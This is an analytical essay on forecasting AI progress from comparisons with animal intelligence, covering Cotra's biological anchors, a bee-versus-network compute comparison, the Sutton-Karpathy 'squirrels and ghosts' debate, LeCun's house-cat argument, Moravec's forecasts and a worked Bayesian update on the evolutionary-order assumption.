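Progress in mathematics has since been closer to what Yudkowsky expected. In the ability profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4, a model from 2023, got four of the ten points for mathematics, on tests that went no further than calculus. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis. But AI crossed the human range in mathematics without first passing the level of a mouse. Alexander's essay discussed the distances between the levels and assumed their order.

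### Cotra's anchors and the honeybee

Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), assumes that a program with about as much computing power as a brain should be able to do roughly as much. This use of animals is less demanding because it doesn't require machines to pass a mouse's level before a monkey's.

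Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander's 2026 retrospective, explains the method. Cotra estimated how much computing the training would take and how fast the supply was growing, then worked out when there would be enough. She got the first estimate by averaging several guesses from biology, called "anchors". One anchor counted all the calculations that animal brains had done in the course of evolution, and nematode worms accounted for nearly all of them.

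To support the link between computing and ability, Cotra argued that image-recognition programs were about as good as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computing. Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked the comparison in a post signed guicost, *how does bee learning compare with machine learning*.

Shor took the bees' scores from a 2004 experiment. A bee flew into a small maze, saw a picture, and then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. Over three days and about 80 rewards, each bee learned to pick the picture that matched the first one exactly. When the experimenters then used pictures that matched only in kind, such as two different landscapes or two different star-shaped flowers, the bees still chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

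By Shor's calculation, that is equivalent to about 55% with five choices. A neural network from 2019 scored 72.8% on a five-choice test, with pictures nearly as coarse as the bees would have seen. The network did about 2 × 10⁷ calculations per picture. For the bee, Shor estimated

4 × 10⁹ calculations per second × 5 seconds = 2 × 10¹⁰ calculations

or a thousand times as many. Shor was open about how rough this was. The five seconds was a guess, and a bee's brain can do many things besides sorting pictures, which was all the network could do. The bees also needed far fewer examples. A commenter who summarised the study for the Alignment Newsletter thought it unfair to the bees, and guessed that a transformative system might need 20 times less computing than a human brain, not 1,000 times less.

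Putting the thousandfold difference into Cotra's model moved its median date from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor recommended moving it only to 2045, which is still a large change to base on one skill in one insect.

Cotra's date now looks too late, but the animals aren't the main reason. According to Astral Codex Ten, she expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors, this meant that the effective supply of computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. At those rates, growing by twelve powers of ten takes

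12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years
12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, that is the difference between 2042 and 2032. At the faster rate, Shor's factor of a thousand changes the forecast by only about three years. Someone using Cotra's method should therefore spend more time measuring growth than choosing between a bee and a mouse.

### Squirrels and ghosts

In September 2025, two well-known AI researchers began to disagree about whether animals are a useful guide. One was Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that researchers should try to understand what makes humans special, because no other animal can go to the Moon. Sutton replied that if people understood a squirrel, they would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. He called language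 "just a small veneer on the surface".

Sutton thinks intelligence is achieving goals by learning from what happens. A squirrel does this when it tries things, sees the results and changes what it does. A language model instead learns what a person would say. In his view, it has no real expectation about what will happen next, so it can't be surprised. He also argues that no animal learns by copying examples of correct behaviour.

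Patel gave two counterexamples. The first was Arctic seal hunting, which takes so many steps that nobody could work them out alone, so young hunters have to imitate their elders. Sutton accepted this, but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. The second was a model that had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Patel said surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, but has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

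Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied within days in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025), objecting that a squirrel does not start from nothing. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within an hour or so, and it could never learn that by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for a reward. Most of the ability comes from evolution. AI companies can't rerun evolution, but they can train on the internet, and Karpathy calls this training "our crappy evolution". Trask similarly argues in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that learning from human text saves an enormous amount of computation, because the system doesn't have to rediscover what people already know.

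Karpathy concludes that companies are making "ghosts", imperfect imitations of the people who wrote the training text, rather than animals. He thinks ghosts might become more like animals with further training, or might stay as different from them as planes are from birds. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy adds a reason for their uneven abilities. Evolution pushes animals to be competent at many things at once, because an animal that fails at any vital task dies. A language model can miscount the letters in "strawberry" without any comparable consequence. Its abilities depend on its training data and which tasks its developers rewarded, which gives no reason to expect them to develop in the same order as an animal's.

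Patel questioned the comparison with evolution in his *Andrej Karpathy*, recorded the next month. He objected that evolution seems to supply a way of learning, while training on text supplies knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that training on text supplies both, and that models might even do better with less of the knowledge.

Karpathy rejected the comparison with animals but still didn't expect human-level AI soon. In the same interview, he guessed that agents able to work like an employee or an intern were about ten years away, partly because existing agents couldn't keep learning on the job. Sutton has since given language models some credit, and now says they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

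Sutton's claim that language models make no changes when something unexpected happens has not held up well. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 by acting and watching the results. Sutton could still say that the model itself hadn't learned, because it kept what it found in notes and not in its parameters, but it did change its behavior.

Sutton's squirrel remark is also less useful to a forecaster than it sounds. He says that understanding a squirrel would be nearly enough for understanding a person. A forecaster who concludes that human-level AI is far off because nobody has built a squirrel needs a different claim, that there is no other way to reach human-level AI.

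### No cat, so no human

LeCun makes that further claim, or something close to it. The Next Web reports that in July he cited the lack of domestic robots, and of any machine that can do what a house cat does, as proof that language models won't lead to real intelligence. In an April lecture at Brown University, he said that within five years researchers might "at the very best" be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level AI, without having reached it.

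At Brown he also gave a reason unrelated to cats, which is that AI has been harder than people expected for 70 years. Moravec's own forecasts partly support this. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) says that in 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could produce enough computing power for human-level AI in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s his estimate was 20 years, and by the mid-1980s it was 2020 or 2030. But Cotra's forecast was too late, so forecasts in the field haven't always been too early.

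The argument from cats, Moravec's schedule, and the line from the mouse to Einstein all depend on the assumption that machines gain abilities in roughly the order in which evolution produced them. Without this evolutionary-order assumption, the lack of cat-level AI would not be evidence that Einstein-level AI is far off.

### What arrived first

The assumption can't be literally true of every animal trait, since robots can see without first developing fur, but it is useful when applied to broad abilities. The table compares five of these, from oldest to most recent, with approximate dates.

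| Ability | In animals or people | In machines |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around obstacles | Over 500 million years ago | Still well short of a cat |
| Recognising objects by sight | Around 500 million years ago | 2012 |
| Conversation | At least tens of thousands of years ago | 2022 |
| Research mathematics | Over 2,000 years ago | 2026 |
| Championship chess | The last few centuries | 1997 |

The five abilities make ten pairs, and the assumption is right about three of them, because object recognition came before conversation, which came before research mathematics. It is wrong about the other seven because chess came too early and movement is late. A different list would give a different count, and this one includes two favourite examples of Moravec's paradox. But the assumption failed badly on the gap between movement and mathematics, which forecasters care a great deal about.

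Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, recalls that the first reasoning programs were as good as human beginners at a single narrow task, but that in the 1960s computers with cameras and mechanical arms took hours to find and move a few blocks, which was "much worse than a toddler". He told IT World Canada that it is "much, much harder for a computer to vacuum the rug than to prove theorems". In the same article, he forecast that robots would evolve to reptilian, then mammalian and finally human intelligence.

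He could hold both views because his schedule was for complete robots. Theorem-proving programs could exist at any time, but he expected human-level minds to come from joining much better versions of them to robots that could already see, move and rehearse their actions. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore doesn't refute the order he predicted for robots, though it shows that reasoning can reach or pass the best human level before the rest of the robot is ready.

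### Updating on the mathematics

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can show how much this should matter. Imagine a forecaster in 2010 who thinks the evolutionary-order assumption is 60% likely to be true. If it is true, AI should reach expert mathematics before anyone builds a cat-like robot only 5% of the time. If it is false, the order is anyone's guess, so the chance is 50%. These numbers are invented. Once the mathematics has arrived first, the probability that the assumption is true becomes

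(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.50) = 0.03 / 0.23 ≈ 13%

The assumption's probability falls from 60% to 13% because the result was ten times as likely if the assumption was false (50%) as if it was true (5%).

A forecaster who started at 90% would still be at 47% afterwards. Changing the 5% also makes a big difference. Someone who believed in the order but thought, as Moravec did, that theorems are easier for computers than rugs might have given the result a 20% chance. Starting from 60%, that forecaster ends up at about 38%. LeCun's view that mathematics is an exception has the same effect, but the assumption predicts less once it allows exceptions. If AI can learn mathematics out of order, a forecaster needs some reason to think it can't do the same with designing drugs or running a company.

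### What doesn't follow from a missing cat

It follows that "below a cat" is weak evidence that superhuman reasoning or automated research is a long way off. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI has a 5% chance of automating most research within five years if the evolutionary order holds, and a 40% chance if it doesn't. One still gives the assumption 60%, and the other has updated to 13%. Their forecasts are

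0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 40% = 19%
0.13 × 5% + 0.87 × 40% ≈ 35%

The second forecast depends almost entirely on the 40%, which has to come from evidence about research itself, such as how long a project AI can complete without help. The comparison with a cat barely affects the result. The same would be true for someone who had looked at research directly and put that figure at 10%, so this is not an argument for short timelines.

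An AI that surpasses humans at mathematics is weak evidence that capable robots are near. A model can attempt a math problem thousands of times in an afternoon, and a computer can check its proofs. A robot learning to carry a tray can only practice at the speed it physically moves, and each mistake may break a glass. Simulation helps, but only to the extent that the simulated tray behaves like a real one.

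The one real link between the two is that an AI good at research may find better ways to train robots, and a forecaster should allow for that. Even then, someone has to build the robots and test them.

### Milestones and bottlenecks

Animal levels work better as calibration points when forecasters split them into single abilities. Moravec forecast robots at the level of a lizard, but nobody can say when a robot reached that level, or whether one has. His slides also included a forecast that around 2010 a small vacuum cleaner would map a home, plan its own routes, recharge itself and empty its dust into a larger container. Robot vacuums that did all of this went on sale in 2018. His date was about eight years early, which is useful to know when reading his other dates.

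A milestone should include reliability, because a single success in a laboratory is weak evidence of when a robot will be useful. In Scientific American, Moravec describes customers who wanted six months without trouble and rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month, then wedged themselves in a corner or fell down stairs. "A robot that gets onto unfamiliar shelves as reliably as a cat" would be a good milestone for forecasting robots that have to climb, but not for forecasting AI that writes mathematical proofs.

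Physical skill also matters to forecasts about research wherever the research needs hands. Suppose 40% of the time in a chemistry project goes on work at the bench. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would finish at most

1 / 0.40 = 2.5 times as fast

People can do the bench work, so clumsy robots would slow such research but not stop it, and a rich laboratory could hire more people. Mathematics and most software involve almost no physical work, so this limit hardly applies to them. But an economy that runs without human labour would need robots that can cope with stairs and clutter, so LeCun's complaint about the missing domestic robot is relevant to forecasting such an economy.

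### LeCun's best reply

LeCun could reply, without relying on the evolutionary order, that AI struggles in the physical world because it can't predict the results of its own actions, and that abstract work needs this ability too. The comparison with a cat would then matter as evidence of the missing ability rather than as a level on a ladder. A scientist choosing between two experiments has to guess how each will turn out, and a manager has to guess how people will react to a decision. At Brown University, LeCun called choosing actions without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action". Mathematics would be a misleading guide to other abstract work because, as Sutton said, its consequences can be computed.

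This is a serious argument, and the evidence so far is mixed. METR's finding that models are bad at designing AI evaluations fits LeCun's view, because designing a good test requires predicting how the systems that take it will behave. But a simpler explanation is that models get little training on work that a computer can't mark. GPT-6 Astra's success at working out the rules of new games and planning with them counts against LeCun's view, although the games are much tidier than a laboratory.

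Some future results would support his view. Language models might keep improving at proofs and programs but stall on long projects where mistakes are hard to undo. They might analyse the results of experiments very well but still predict them poorly. The evidence would be strongest if a system built around a world model chose experiments better than language models that cost as much to train.

It would count heavily against LeCun if agents built on language models ran good research programmes for months, choosing experiments that produced useful results, while robots were still worse than cats at getting around a house. That would show that research doesn't require whatever robots lack. If a robot built on a language model had a cat's abilities, he could still be right that intelligence needs a world model, but he would be wrong about which technology can learn one.

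Tests in factories could help separate LeCun's explanation from the simpler one about marking. The Next Web reports that he expects world models to be used first to control factories and engines, where sensors show within minutes or hours whether a prediction was right. Developers could train a language model and a JEPA system on the same sensor records, mark both automatically, and compare how well they predict the effects of a change to the controls. If the language model did about as well as the JEPA system, its earlier failures probably came from a lack of marked practice. If it did much worse, LeCun would have evidence that the design causes the gap, and a forecaster would have more reason to expect similar trouble in research.
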